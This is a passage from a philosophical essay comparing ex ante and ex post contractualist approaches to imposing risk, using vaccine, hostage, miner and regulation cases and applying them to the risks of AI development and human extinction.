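| Selective | 10 for 999,000 children, 0 for 1,000 | 0, for 1,000 children |

An ex ante contractualist looks at the prospects. The worst prospect that any child faces is 9.99 with the risky vaccine, 8 with the partial vaccine and 0 with the selective one, so she ranks the vaccines in that order. An ex post contractualist looks at the results. With a million children, it is practically certain that the risky vaccine will fail at least one, and that child will lose far more than the use of a leg. The ex post contractualist therefore puts the partial vaccine first and sees little to choose between the risky vaccine and the selective one. (Strictly, contractualists compare what each child loses relative to the alternative, but this doesn't change the ranking. A child who dies after getting the risky vaccine loses the 8 she would have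 had with the partial one, while a child with a paralysed leg loses 2.)

Frick thinks it is a mistake to treat the risky and selective vaccines alike. With the risky vaccine, "we know that someone will die", whereas with the selective vaccine "there is someone whom we know will die". Doctors who chose the selective vaccine could name the 1,000 children who would die, but if they chose the risky vaccine they could not know in advance which children those would be.

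Frick's main argument for the ex ante view starts with a single child. In a case that Suikkanen describes, a girl named Clara must choose between the partial vaccine and the risky one. It makes sense for her to choose the risky one, and if she is unlucky, she has no reason to complain. If she were too young to choose, someone who cared only about her would make the same choice for her. If a second child then falls ill and faces the same odds, Clara's prospects don't change, so the risky vaccine is still best for her, and it is best for the second child for the same reason. We can repeat this step until there are a million children. If the doctors choose the risky vaccine, then whatever happens, they can tell each child (or the child's parents) that "we did what was in your own best interest", which would not be true if they had chosen the partial vaccine.

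The same reasoning applies beyond vaccines. Whenever one option offers everyone the best prospects, someone who cared about any one of them would choose it, and so would someone who cared about each of them in turn. The argument from the single case therefore leads to the ex ante Pareto principle.

An ex post contractualist will object to the step from one child to a million. If Clara is the only patient, she will probably live, but among a million children some will certainly die. According to Suikkanen, Frick doesn't see how this certainty could strengthen the complaint of a child who dies. That child had the same odds as Clara and suffered the same loss Clara would have suffered if she had died. It would be strange if the child had a decisive complaint that Clara lacks, just because 999,999 other children were ill too.

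This is a strong reply, but it relies on the doctors not knowing which children will die. Frick's probabilities depend on the evidence people have. He considers an expensive test that would reveal which children a vaccine will fail, and concludes that doctors may skip it if there are "justifiable limits" on what we can expect them to spend on finding out. Doctors who skipped a cheap test would have a much worse excuse. Likewise, an AI company that could learn a lot about a model's dangers by testing it for another few months would have trouble justifying a release by what it knows today.

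The result also depends on the value of a life with one paralysed leg, which Rüger arbitrarily set at 8. At that value, the risky vaccine is better for each child as long as the chance of death stays below 20%. A vaccine that killed one child in six would still give each child an expected value of 8.33, but about 167,000 children would die, and few parents would accept that. Perhaps 8 is too low, or perhaps people have reason to give a chance of death more weight than it gets in an average. Frick's own case doesn't depend on the exact figure, because a 0.1% chance of death is worth taking to avoid any injury that would reduce the value of a healthy life by more than a thousandth.

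### When some people stand to lose

Frick calls a case competitive ex ante when an option improves some people's prospects and worsens other people's, so that the ex ante Pareto principle can't settle it. For example, choosing the selective vaccine over the partial one raises the prospects of 999,000 children from 8 to 10 and lowers those of the other 1,000 from 8 to 0. An ex ante contractualist chooses the option against which the strongest complaint is weakest. The strongest complaint against the partial vaccine is over a loss of 2, and the strongest against the selective vaccine is over a loss of 8, so the contractualist chooses the partial vaccine even though the selective one would do more good in total.

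In another of Frick's examples, a miner called Jones is stuck in a mineshaft and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could instead make the mine safer for 100 other miners, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% and saving two lives on average. Frick argues that we should rescue Jones. If only one other miner were at risk, we would clearly save Jones from certain death instead of reducing that miner's risk by two percentage points. None of the 100 miners has a stronger claim than that one would have, and contractualists don't add claims together. Frick also thinks an ex post contractualist would have to let Jones die. Rüger disputes this because the chance that at least two of the others would die is only about 60%.

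With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save about 20 lives on average. The ex ante view still favours Jones, since no individual miner's claim is stronger than before. Frick admits that this goes too far and suggests that other moral considerations, such as the much greater loss of life, should override contractualism in such cases. That seems sensible, but it means that the policy most justifiable to each person can still be wrong.

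AI development is probably a competitive case if the gamble improves the prospects of a man of eighty with heart failure and worsens those of a girl of ten. An ex ante contractualist would compare what he loses by waiting with what she loses if development goes ahead. The number of people in each position wouldn't matter unless the numbers were so lopsided that Frick's exception applied.

Scanlon had partly changed his mind before Frick's article appeared. In *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska* (2013), he argued that contractualists should sometimes take a risk of harm into account ex ante instead of ex post. Rüger notes that Scanlon credited an earlier version of Frick's article. Suikkanen counts Scanlon as a defender of the ex ante view, but this is a bit too strong, since "sometimes" leaves room for judging some risks by their outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most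 contractualists now either judge ex ante or combine the two perspectives.

### A rule for regulators

Morgan-Knapp used the ex ante view to work out how cautious governments should be. In 1981 President Reagan ordered American federal agencies to choose regulations that maximize net benefits to society, and Presidents Clinton and Obama later reaffirmed this approach. Morgan-Knapp compares it with contractualism in the case of a factory whose pollution gives each of a million people a 1 in 500,000 chance of fatal cancer, so that about two of them will die. If the benefits to each person outweigh the risk, nobody can reasonably object ex ante, so contractualism permits the pollution, as would an agency following Reagan's order.

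Judging risks by each person's prospects makes a difference when some people can expect to lose. Morgan-Knapp suspects that he would be one of them if companies started fracking (fracturing underground rock to release gas) near his home. His property is too small for them to want, so he would face risks to his health and prosperity without being paid for drilling rights. If others gained more than he lost, an agency that adds up gains and losses would allow the drilling. Under Morgan-Knapp's rule, regulators should allow a beneficial risky activity only if no one can expect to be worse off because of it.

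Morgan-Knapp's view is stricter than Frick's. Frick allows a policy that worsens some people's prospects if every alternative would give someone a stronger complaint, while Morgan-Knapp rejects a policy with even one expected loser. The two views differ on the case of Amish farmers, who don't fly but could die if part of a plane fell on them. On the usual ex ante view, as Endörfer explains, the farmers' tiny risk is a weaker complaint than the passengers' loss of air travel, so flights may continue. Morgan-Knapp would require something more for the farmers.

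Others have tried to show that the farmers do benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a farmer who rejects modern life still gains from living in a society where everyone may pursue their own values. In later work, Hansson judges whole sectors, such as transport, by whether they work to each person's advantage. Morgan-Knapp replies that modern transport as a whole is probably still a bad deal for the Amish.

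Morgan-Knapp describes two strategies that let regulators meet his rule without banning things. The rule would be absurd if bans were the only option. Both strategies begin with finding the people who have the most to lose and the least to gain, which is easier if the process is public, because those people or their advocates will often come forward. One is to set stricter safety standards to protect them. A better-built gas well is less likely to leak but costs more, and an agency that maximizes total benefits would weigh the extra cost to companies and consumers against the reduced risk to the neighbours. Morgan-Knapp would consider only whether the neighbours themselves stand to gain more than they lose, so he would usually require a safer well.

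Safety standards can't eliminate every risk, so regulators can also redirect some of the benefits to people who would otherwise lose. A tax on air travel could pay for medical care or schools for the Amish, and gas companies could pay people who live near their wells. Regulators could also guarantee compensation to anyone who later suffers harm, which improves everybody's prospects in advance. Ordinary lawsuits are unreliable because victims often have to prove negligence, so Morgan-Knapp suggests making companies pay even if they were careful. Since a company might run out of money or hide its liabilities in a separate firm, he also suggests that companies pay into a victims' fund in proportion to the risk they create. Regulators could also require companies to buy bonds covering the worst possible damage, and would later repay them, with interest, whatever victims hadn't needed.

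Morgan-Knapp notes that payments made afterward can't help someone who dies almost instantly, so people who gain nothing from such a risk may need to receive something beforehand. To meet his rule for a risk of extinction, an AI company would have to make its systems safer, pay people in advance, or guarantee them a large enough share of the gains if things go well. It would have to do this for everyone at risk, including people who never use AI.

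The rule could also encourage companies to put their risks on the poor, because a given payment usually improves a poor person's prospects more than a rich person's. Morgan-Knapp answers that the poor wouldn't be worse off and would often gain. He concedes that his rule takes no account of the past injustices that made some of them poor.

### Compensation for Jeb

Endörfer argues that the ex ante view can't explain why victims should receive proper compensation. In his version of the air travel case, Jeb is an Amish farmer who loses his left arm when debris from a plane hits him. Ten million people live under flight paths without benefiting from the flights, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury, so about ten will be injured this way. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for the harm. The airlines could pay each victim that amount, or pay all ten million people 50 cents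 in advance and give the victims nothing more. Either plan would cost about $5 million and give each person an expected payment of 50 cents.

Someone who looks only at expected value has no reason to prefer the plan that pays Jeb $500,000 over the advance payment, and would have to prefer the advance payment if it rose to a dollar. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb, after he has lost his arm, that nobody owes him anything more.

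A defender of the ex ante view could say that we have a separate duty to help people in serious trouble. Endörfer replies that this duty might get Jeb to a hospital but probably wouldn't replace his lost earnings. If the duty did cover all of Jeb's losses, an ex post contractualist could permit air travel too, because nobody would end up with a serious loss. The ex ante view would then lose its main advantage, that it allows useful activities the ex post view forbids.

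One could also reply that people are averse to risk and would rather have the insurance. Endörfer thinks a larger advance payment, such as $10,000, would change their minds. Paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion instead of $5 million. He argues that no one has to bear much of the extra cost if enough people share it. But even if 100 million passengers shared it, each would have to pay $1,000 and could reasonably object. His argument works better if people would accept a few dollars, which seems likely when the risk is one in a million.

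In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the story, the debris kills Jeb, and no payment can make up for his death. An ex post contractualist who permits flying because the airlines compensate the injured would still have to explain why the airlines may fly when some of the victims will die.

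## Objections to judging by prospects, and the revised tests

Frick's doctors can tell the parents of a child who has died that they acted in that child's best interest, but only because they didn't know which children the risky vaccine would fail to protect. Critics of the ex ante view think a justification shouldn't depend on ignorance in this way. Some go back to judging by outcomes, while others keep the ex ante view but let only some kinds of uncertainty weaken a complaint.

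### What Teresa would do if she knew

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, imagine two ten-year-old boys, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa treats them. She can make only one of two medicines and must give it to both boys. The safe medicine leaves both with considerably impaired sight (a value of 0.8), so that they can read newsprint only with difficulty. The risky medicine leaves one boy with perfect sight (a value of 1) and the other with severely impaired sight (a value of 0.65), able to make out only basic shapes at a short distance. Each boy has an even chance of either outcome.

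| | If Adam is lucky | If Bill is lucky | Each boy's prospects beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe medicine | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Risky medicine | Adam 1, Bill 0.65 | Adam 0.65, Bill 1 | 0.825 |

The risky medicine gives each boy better prospects, so under the ex ante Pareto principle Teresa should choose it. But suppose she knew which boy would be unlucky. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that she should then choose the safe medicine, because it matters more to help the boy who would end up worse off. This holds whether that boy is Adam or Bill, so she already knows that she would choose the safe medicine if she had full information. They regard it as a basic principle of rationality that she should therefore choose the safe medicine now.

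This argument won't persuade a utilitarian, who would pick the risky medicine in both cases because it produces a total of 1.65 instead of 1.6. It is aimed at people who give extra weight to whoever is worse off. It applies in much the same way to contractualists, since they give priority to the strongest individual complaint.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve doubt that Teresa can justify her choice to each boy by saying that she did what a guardian who cared only about him would have done with the same information. Suppose Teresa knows that a medicine will favour Adam, but Bill's guardian thinks the boys have equal chances and asks for the medicine. She can't justify giving it by pointing to the guardian's request, since she knows that the guardian is misinformed. In the original case she doesn't know which boy will lose, but she knows that if each boy had a fully informed guardian, one of the guardians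 would object.

An ex ante contractualist can answer that Bill's guardian isn't making a mistake in the original case, because nobody knows more than he does. A better reply, which Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve discuss, is that an equal chance may be valuable in itself. If Bill ends up with the severe impairment, his situation is perhaps less unfair because he could have been the lucky one. Teresa could take this into account when she imagines having full information, and might then prefer the risky medicine. But this reply relies on fairness rather than on the boys' expected well-being, so it doesn't save the ex ante Pareto principle.

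Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument is less convincing for adults. If Adam and Bill were grown men who understood the odds and both asked for the risky medicine, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve would still let Teresa refuse, partly because the medicine is hers. But the men would actually be consenting to the risk, and that seems a good reason to let them take it.

The same conflict arose in 2009, when the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties because it judged that the expected harms slightly outweighed the expected benefits for each woman. Without routine screening, though, more women die early of cancers that doctors could have caught. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve agree that a doctor shouldn't advise a woman to have a test that is bad for her on balance, but they think public officials also have a duty to those who end up worst off. Officials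 might, for example, take money from services that give every woman a modest benefit and spend it on reducing false alarms, so that screening becomes worthwhile for each woman who has it. They could have reason to do this even if it left every woman's overall prospects slightly worse.

Frick's vaccine case doesn't quite fit the argument. The principle applies only if Teresa would rank the options the same way in every possible state of the world, and the risky vaccine could work for all one million children. The chance of that is less than 1 in 10^434, so it would be odd for the conclusion to depend on it. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, makes a similar point about a coin toss that will harm one of two people. The coin might land on its edge and harm nobody, but this hardly changes whether someone may toss it. If near-certainty is enough, anyone who rejects the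 selective vaccine, which kills 1,000 known children, should reject the risky one too.

### Lost records and opaque boxes

Rüger changes the selective vaccine case so that nobody knows which children will die. Doctors have tested all the children and found that exactly 1,000 carry a gene that will make the vaccine useless to them, but the computer system crashed before anyone saw who they were. As far as anybody knows, each child has a 0.1% chance of dying and therefore an expected value of 9.99, the same as with the risky vaccine. An ex ante contractualist must therefore allow this vaccine, although she would forbid it if the doctors knew which children carried the gene.

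Rüger thinks the missing list makes no moral difference. Suppose two such vaccines would each fail a different group of 1,000 unknown children, and the doctors pick one at random. Before they use it, someone recovers the records showing which children it would fail, but not the records for the other vaccine. The ex ante contractualist now has to switch to the other vaccine, because it still gives every child good prospects, and a different 1,000 children will die just because nobody recovered their records.

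In his other case, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, 25 of extra-heavy glass and one of ordinary glass. You must choose between letting him fire one shot at the ordinary box, which will kill the person inside, and letting him fire at the other 25. The heavy glass will stop those bullets, but the debris will permanently disfigure the hostages, reducing each one's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you refuse to choose, he will kill everyone.

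When the boxes are transparent, you can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the ordinary one. Every contractualist would save her, since she stands to lose 10 and nobody else stands to lose more than 0.5. Now the villain makes the boxes opaque, so that any of the 26 might be in the ordinary one. We can work out the prospects of one hostage, Ann:

- If he fires at the ordinary box, she has a 25/26 chance of escaping unharmed and a 1/26 chance of dying: 25/26 × 10 + 1/26 × 0 = 9.62.
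- If he fires at the heavy boxes, she has a 1/26 chance of escaping unharmed and a 25/26 chance of disfigurement: 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 = 9.52.

The first option is better for Ann and, by the same calculation, for each of the others, so the ex ante contractualist has to let the villain kill whoever is in the ordinary box.

The result depends on how many hostages are in the heavy boxes. With 20, the two options give each hostage equal prospects, and with 21, each has better prospects if the villain fires at the ordinary box. But 20 is also the number at which the disfigurements add up to the loss of one life (20 × 0.5 = 10). So once nobody can see into the boxes, the ex ante contractualist reaches the same conclusion that a utilitarian would reach by adding up the harms. Rüger's main charge is that contractualists refuse to let many small harms outweigh one person's death, yet ex ante contractualists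 allow it as soon as they don't know who that person is.

Frick fairly describes this calculation as "counting the numbers without aggregating". The more hostages there are in heavy boxes, the better Ann's odds of not being in the ordinary one, so the number matters to her personally and nobody has to add up different people's losses. Rüger answers that the number doesn't change what anyone will actually suffer. Frick also can't appeal to his exception for cases where much more well-being is at stake, because total well-being favours killing the hostage too.

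Rüger admits that the hostages would all choose the shot at the ordinary box if you could ask them. Their answer would be a strong reason to allow the shot, but it would again be actual consent. Without that consent, the justification to the person in the ordinary box relies on a hypothetical agreement that she would withdraw if she could see her own glass.

### Ann, or the person in the ordinary box

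Mahtani (2017) pointed out in *The ex ante pareto principle* that a person's prospects can depend on how we describe them. She develops the point with a medical example in *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* (2020). A doctor expects two patients, Alice and Belinda, and has one dose of a medicine that both need. Reception tells her that a Ms Smith has arrived and a Ms Jones will be late, but she doesn't know which surname belongs to which woman. A full dose is worth 10 to a patient, half a dose 4 and no dose 0.

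If the doctor gives the dose to whoever arrives first, Alice and Belinda each have an even chance of getting it, so their prospects are 5 each. Splitting the dose would give each of them 4, so giving it to the first arrival seems better for everyone. But the same two women are also Ms Smith and Ms Jones, and under this policy Ms Smith is certain to get 10 and Ms Jones is certain to get 0, so Ms Jones would prefer to split the dose. The doctor therefore can't tell whether the policy improves everyone's prospects until she decides which names to use. Similarly, if the villain fires at the ordinary box, Ann's prospects are 9.62 but those of "the person in the ordinary box" are 0, and Ann may be that person.

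Mahtani objects that counting only ordinary names would itself be a moral choice, and that names are easy to invent. We could call whoever is in the ordinary box "Frank" and learn a great deal about Frank without finding out which hostage he is. She also denies that one favourable description is enough. With a little ingenuity we can nearly always find descriptions that divide the total expected well-being equally among people, so the principle would favour whichever policy has the larger total, which is a form of utilitarianism.

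She proposes that a policy counts as better for everyone only if it is better under every way of describing the people affected. The shot at the ordinary box fails this test. So does Frick's risky vaccine, since it is worse for "the youngest child whom the vaccine will fail", who almost certainly exists. A policy that fails may still be permissible, but its defenders have to weigh complaints and can't simply appeal to the ex ante Pareto principle.

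Mahtani's proposal is very strict. It rejects a gamble that would improve Martha's prospects from 4 to 4.5 and leave Neil at 15 whatever happens, even though this seems to benefit her without making anyone worse off. The gamble fails because we can invent a description that picks out Neil if a coin has landed heads and Martha if it has landed tails, and the gamble is worse for the person so described. Bovens (2024), in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, objects that the proposal would also stop us from using lotteries to allocate things fairly. Two patients who draw lots for a kidney have equal chances under their own names, but not under the descriptions "the winner" and "the loser". We probably need some way of ruling out descriptions, even if ordinary names don't deserve special treatment.

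### Officials who could find out

These objections matter most when someone could learn more and chooses not to. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve hold that if Teresa could easily find out whom a medicine would favour, without giving anything up, she would have to do so. Otherwise she couldn't excuse herself to the losing boy by saying she hadn't known. Frick would agree, as long as finding out takes little effort.

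Even so, the simple ex ante test gives officials a reason to avoid information. The test allows someone who wants to spare the 25 hostages to let the villain fire at the ordinary box as long as she doesn't look inside it. If she looks, she has to save the person she sees. Similarly, the developer of a medical chatbot that gives dangerous advice to people with one rare condition can describe this as a tiny risk to every user, until it runs tests that show which users are in danger. Those users would then have a much stronger complaint. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle removes the advantage of not looking, at least when an official can already tell what she would decide if she looked.

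### Going back to outcomes

According to Suikkanen, the philosopher Sune Holm responds to these problems by defending the ex post view. Holm holds that it counts against a policy if somebody is certain to suffer serious harm, even if nobody knows who it will be.

Suikkanen illustrates the appeal of the ex post view with a case from Sophia Reibetanz Moreau. A hundred labourers are about to work in a field with one unexploded mine, which one of them is certain to hit. The only person who can operate the mine detector is unwell and will catch pneumonia if she goes out. The explosion would be ten times as bad for its victim as pneumonia would be for her. Ex ante, each labourer has only a 1% chance of that harm, so each one's complaint is a tenth as strong as hers and she may stay in bed. Ex post, the victim's complaint is ten times as strong as hers, so she has to go, which seems to be the right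 answer in this case.

In Frick's vaccine case, Holm's approach leads to the partial vaccine. One worry is that this approach would also forbid air travel and bridge building. Holm's answer, as Suikkanen reports it, is that these activities also save lives, so banning them would leave some people with a complaint about death too. This answer works well for ambulances but less well for holiday flights, and it doesn't help with the vaccine, since no child would die under the alternative.

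Steuwer raises a further difficulty with a case in which polluted groundwater will make every Californian lose a little finger unless the authorities add a chemical that gives each resident an independent 1 in 40 million chance of dying. With 40 million residents, the chance that at least one will die is about 63%. An ex post contractualist who discounts the worst-off person's complaint only by the 37% chance that no one will die will forbid the chemical. But Santa Barbara County has about 450,000 residents, and the chance that any of them will die is only slightly over 1%, so the county government may be allowed to use it. If every local authority covers a small enough population, they may all use the chemical, yet the state government may not. Every resident would face the same risk either way, so it is hard to see whom the state would be wronging.

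### Adding the risk to the harm

Suikkanen tries to combine the two views. If someone plays Russian roulette on a man and the gun doesn't fire, the man can still complain that he was put at risk. If it does fire, he has two complaints, one about the risk and one about his death. Suikkanen proposes that contractualists compare people's complaints ex post, without discounting any harm that occurs, but add a complaint for the risk each person was exposed to.

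The partial vaccine is certain to leave each child with a paralysed leg, whereas a child who dies from the risky vaccine had only a 0.1% risk of dying. Suikkanen would choose the risky vaccine if complaints about risk are strong enough to make up for the difference between death and a paralysed leg.

Complaints about risk would have to be quite strong for the risky vaccine to win. On Rüger's scale, death is a loss of 10 and a paralysed leg is a loss of 2, compared with full health. If we measure risk by expected loss, certain paralysis is a risk of 2 and a 0.1% chance of death is a risk of 0.01. The risky vaccine then wins only if a unit of risk counts slightly more than four times as much as a unit of actual harm. This also seems to involve some double counting, because a child given the partial vaccine complains about her leg and then again about having been certain to lose the use of it.

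Suikkanen notes that we can treat complaints about risk as stronger or weaker, so some version of his view will match whatever answers we think are right. He sees this as an advantage, but it also means that his view can't tell us whether to choose the risky vaccine until we have decided how much risk should count, and he gives no independent way to decide that. He does explain why the selective vaccine is worse than the risky one, because a child in the doomed group bore a far greater risk than a child who was merely unlucky.

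Suikkanen also argues that if the others leave Frick's trapped miner to die and spend the money on safety, the miner can complain that they broke the assurance people normally give each other to help in an emergency. This complaint favours rescuing him when only about two other lives are at stake. But if there are a million other miners and 20,000 of them will die, Suikkanen thinks the risk they all had to live with outweighs the complaint, so he doesn't need Frick's exception.

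### Chance and ignorance

Steuwer keeps the ex ante view but changes when a low probability of harm weakens a person's complaint. In a case he takes from Michael Otsuka, the government must stop a deadly pathogen in one of two ways. With the first, a Florida man called Bob Johnson will lose a leg. The second will release dust over California and kill the one resident, out of 40 million, who has a particular genetic predisposition, and nobody knows who that is. An ordinary ex ante contractualist would say that each Californian has only a 1 in 40 million chance of dying, and would choose the dust. Steuwer replies that the person with the predisposition already exists and is certain to die if the dust is released, so this person's complaint counts in full and outweighs Bob's.

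Suppose the victim is chosen not by the dust but by a roulette wheel that picks one Californian truly at random. Before the wheel spins, it isn't true of anyone that they are going to die. Each person has only a small complaint about a small chance of death, and Steuwer would let the wheel spin to save Bob's leg. He calls the victim of the dust doomed and the victim of the wheel luckless. We can honestly tell a luckless person that she had a very good chance of surviving, but we can't say that to a doomed person, even if we didn't know it would be her.

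Steuwer also uses a story from the Second World War that Anatol Rapoport told but couldn't vouch for. At an air base in the Pacific, only one plane in four survived its missions. A proposed plan would have sent out half the planes with more bombs and too little fuel to return, and excused the other half from flying missions. This would have doubled each pilot's chance of survival to one in two, but the base rejected it. Steuwer thinks the plan would be just as objectionable if nobody knew which planes had enough fuel.

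A fair draw for the planes might itself be a matter of chance, so Steuwer borrows Frick's decomposition test, which requires each step of a policy to be justifiable to each person at the time it is carried out. Sending up a pilot who can't get back fails this test, even though drawing lots passes. Frick uses the test against the lottery for medical experiments, since researchers couldn't justify the experiment itself to the person being experimented on. Frick would have more trouble objecting to the secret version of the plan, because at take-off every pilot still has an even chance as far as anyone knows. Steuwer says an ex post contractualist would also approve of the plan, because fewer pilots would be likely to die.

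Steuwer's verdict in the vaccine case depends on why the vaccine fails. If it fails because of random mutations, the children it fails are luckless and doctors may use it. If it fails because of genes that the children already have, some of them are doomed, and doctors should use the partial vaccine instead. Steuwer argues that this difference matters because hypothetical agreement has no weight if it comes from ignorance. A child who knew everything about herself would still accept a favourable gamble on random mutations, but a child who knew she had the fatal gene would refuse.

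One might object that nothing is really random if the laws of physics determine everything. Steuwer answers that we should look for chance at the level at which people act. People can choose to flip a coin, but they can't choose to flip it with a force of exactly 0.18345 newtons, so their choice doesn't settle how it will land. Once the coin has landed under someone's hand, the result is no longer a matter of chance, and we just don't know what it is. He thinks road and air accidents are matters of chance in this sense, which is why he can permit driving and flying.

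This distinction can be hard to apply. A plane may crash next week because of a crack already in its engine, and it isn't clear whether its passengers are luckless or doomed. A flaw in an AI model that has finished training raises the same question. Steuwer's view also faces an objection when the outcome is truly random. If the wheel would kill ten Californians instead of one, he would still save Bob's leg, since each resident's risk is only 1 in 4 million. He accepts this, but allows that enough deaths could override Bob's complaint.

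### Which risks the tests allow

Philosophers haven't settled on one of these tests. Rüger surveyed the debate in *Contractualism and Risk* (2025), and Endörfer still treated the ex ante and ex post views as rivals that year. According to Steuwer, ex post contractualists should want a principle that treats two options alike if we expect the same number of deaths from each. Under this principle, one certain death is no worse than an even chance of two deaths or none. But Steuwer also argued that ex post contractualists can't keep the principle. In December 2025, Zameska then argued in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* that no form of contractualism can accept it.

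The table compares the partial vaccine with two others. One fails at random, and the other is certain to fail 1,000 children, though nobody knows which ones.

| Test | May doctors use a vaccine that fails at random? | May they use one that fails 1,000 unnamed children? |
|---|---|---|
| Frick's ex ante test | Yes | Yes |
| Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle, for someone who rejects the selective vaccine | No, if near-certainty is enough | No |
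| Holm's ex post view | No | No |
| Suikkanen's combination | Yes, if risk counts heavily enough | Harder to justify, because the doomed bear more risk |
| Steuwer's test | Yes | No |

All of these tests would allow either vaccine if the only alternative were to do nothing. Without a vaccine every child would die, so the children whom the vaccine fails are no worse off. The tests would also allow an ambulance service that occasionally kills a pedestrian but saves many more people, if everyone is about equally likely to need it. The victims' complaints are no stronger than those of the patients who would die without the service, and there are fewer victims than such patients.

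Only the simple ex ante test clearly allows the shot at the ordinary box and the vaccine with the lost records. In both cases it is already settled who will lose, each loser gives up far more than anyone else gains, and the justification works only because nobody knows who the losers are. A company whose AI system will help most people and ruin a few therefore can't rely on everyone's good prospects to justify the system if it is already settled who those few are. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument doesn't apply, however, when everyone is sure to share the same fate, because Teresa would then not be sacrificing an unlucky Bill for a lucky Adam.

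## When the risk is that everyone dies together

In the vaccine and hostage cases, some people end up better off than those who die. Extinction would leave nobody better off, because it is a correlated risk, which means it kills everyone or no one. This weakens several objections to judging by prospects, but it also makes it harder to say whose prospects count.

### Two policies with the same odds

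Suppose a government can choose between two policies with the same benefits. The first gives each of the world's eight billion people an independent 1% risk of death. It will kill about 80 million people, and the total will almost certainly be within 50,000 of that. The second has a 1% chance of killing everyone at once and a 99% chance of killing nobody. Its expected death toll is also 80 million.

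Each person has a 1% chance of dying under either policy, so the two are equal on the ex ante test. In practice people's prospects would differ a little between the policies, because people care about one another. Under the first policy, where the risks are independent, someone with fifty close friends and relatives has about a 40% chance of losing at least one of them. Under the second, if anyone dies, everyone does, and nobody is left to grieve. But many people hope to leave something behind, and extinction would destroy it. An ex ante contractualist can count both of these effects, since they bear on individuals, but she can't count the possible end of humanity as a further objection to the second policy.

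Ex post tests do distinguish between the policies. The philosopher Emma Curran explains how to count complaints when it isn't certain that anyone will die in *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk* (2022). In one of her examples, there is a 60% chance that exactly one of five people will develop a fatal disease, and nobody knows which. An ex post contractualist counts one complaint of death, from whoever would die, and discounts it by 40% because it may never arise.

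Under the independent policy, tens of millions of deaths are practically certain, so nearly 80 million complaints of death count at full strength. Under the correlated policy, eight billion people might die, but each complaint has only 1% of full strength. Someone who compares complaints one at a time will therefore find the risk of extinction much easier to justify. Holm's objection to policies that are certain to harm somebody also doesn't apply to the correlated policy.

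A policy that is certain to kill 1,000 people picked at random is harder to justify ex post than a 1% chance of extinction, because the strongest complaint against it is a full complaint of death. This is hard to accept, since the 1% chance of extinction kills 80,000 times as many people on average. The ex ante test does better here, because a 1% risk of death gives each person a far stronger complaint than a risk of 1 in 8 million. Critics of the ex ante test who judge policies by their outcomes instead, in order to protect the victims of risky vaccines, therefore gain no extra protection against extinction.

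### Sharing one fate

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument about full information depended on Teresa knowing that one of the boys would lose. In earlier work, Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, explained why the argument lapses when people win or lose together. He used examples like these, in which a coin toss decides how well Ann and Bob fare:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
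| Safe option | Ann 2, Bob 2 | Ann 2, Bob 2 |
| Opposite fates | Ann 4, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 4 |
| Shared fate | Ann 4, Bob 4 | Ann 0, Bob 0 |

Ann and Bob each expect 2 from every option. If the gamble gives them opposite fates, an observer already knows that one of them will end up with 4 and the other with 0. The coin toss only determines who gets which, so if she cares about inequality she can reject the gamble now. If Ann and Bob share the same fate, the observer would take the gamble if she knew the coin would land heads and refuse it if she knew it would land tails, so imagining full information doesn't help her decide.

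Fleurbaey thinks an observer should go by expected well-being when everyone will share the same outcome, since "the population is similar to just one person taking a risk". If such a gamble is good for each person, an observer who forbids it is just being more cautious on their behalf than they would be themselves. He therefore keeps the Pareto principle for equally shared risks, though he rejects it when a risk will create losers.

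He also shows how to combine this principle with a dislike of inequality. For each possible outcome, we find the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then average these levels by probability. Suppose that living is worth 100 and dying 0, and that we consider one person at 100 and another at 0 as good as two people at 25. We can then compare three hazards that each give two people a 50% chance of death:

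- If exactly one of them is sure to die, the value is 25.
- If their risks are independent, it is 1/4 × 100 + 1/2 × 25 + 1/4 × 0 = 37.5.
- If both live or both die, it is 1/2 × 100 + 1/2 × 0 = 50.

Fleurbaey ranks the hazards in this order for anyone who dislikes inequality, and by the same reasoning, the correlated policy for eight billion people is better than the independent one. He expects some readers to object that we must avoid a catastrophe for everyone no matter what. He thinks this objection seems attractive mainly because a catastrophe for one generation can endanger the existence of the next. His model leaves that danger out by assuming a fixed population that already includes future people. But when the gamble risks extinction, the size of the population depends on its outcome, so Fleurbaey's result supports a defender of AI only if people who would never be born have no complaint.

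Dying on the same day also doesn't make people's lives equal. A girl of ten would have had seventy fewer years of life than a man of eighty. Fleurbaey's method compares whole lives, and it can also include people who are already dead. He admits this is awkward, but says it isn't absurd to worry about gambles that might leave people worse off than their ancestors. Children who died in an AI catastrophe would have had much shorter lives than most of their parents and grandparents.

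How the benefits are distributed if AI development goes well also matters. Suppose ten people are all at 5. If development goes well, nine of them rise to 7, but one, and nobody knows who, loses her livelihood and falls to 1. There is also a 1% chance that everyone dies and falls to 0. Each person's prospects improve from 5 to 0.99 × (0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 1), or about 6.3, so AI development passes the ex ante test. But a contractualist with full information would reject it whatever the outcome. If it goes well, one person loses 4 while nobody else gains more than 2, and if it goes badly, everyone loses 5. The full-information argument therefore still applies, even though the catastrophe would affect everyone equally.

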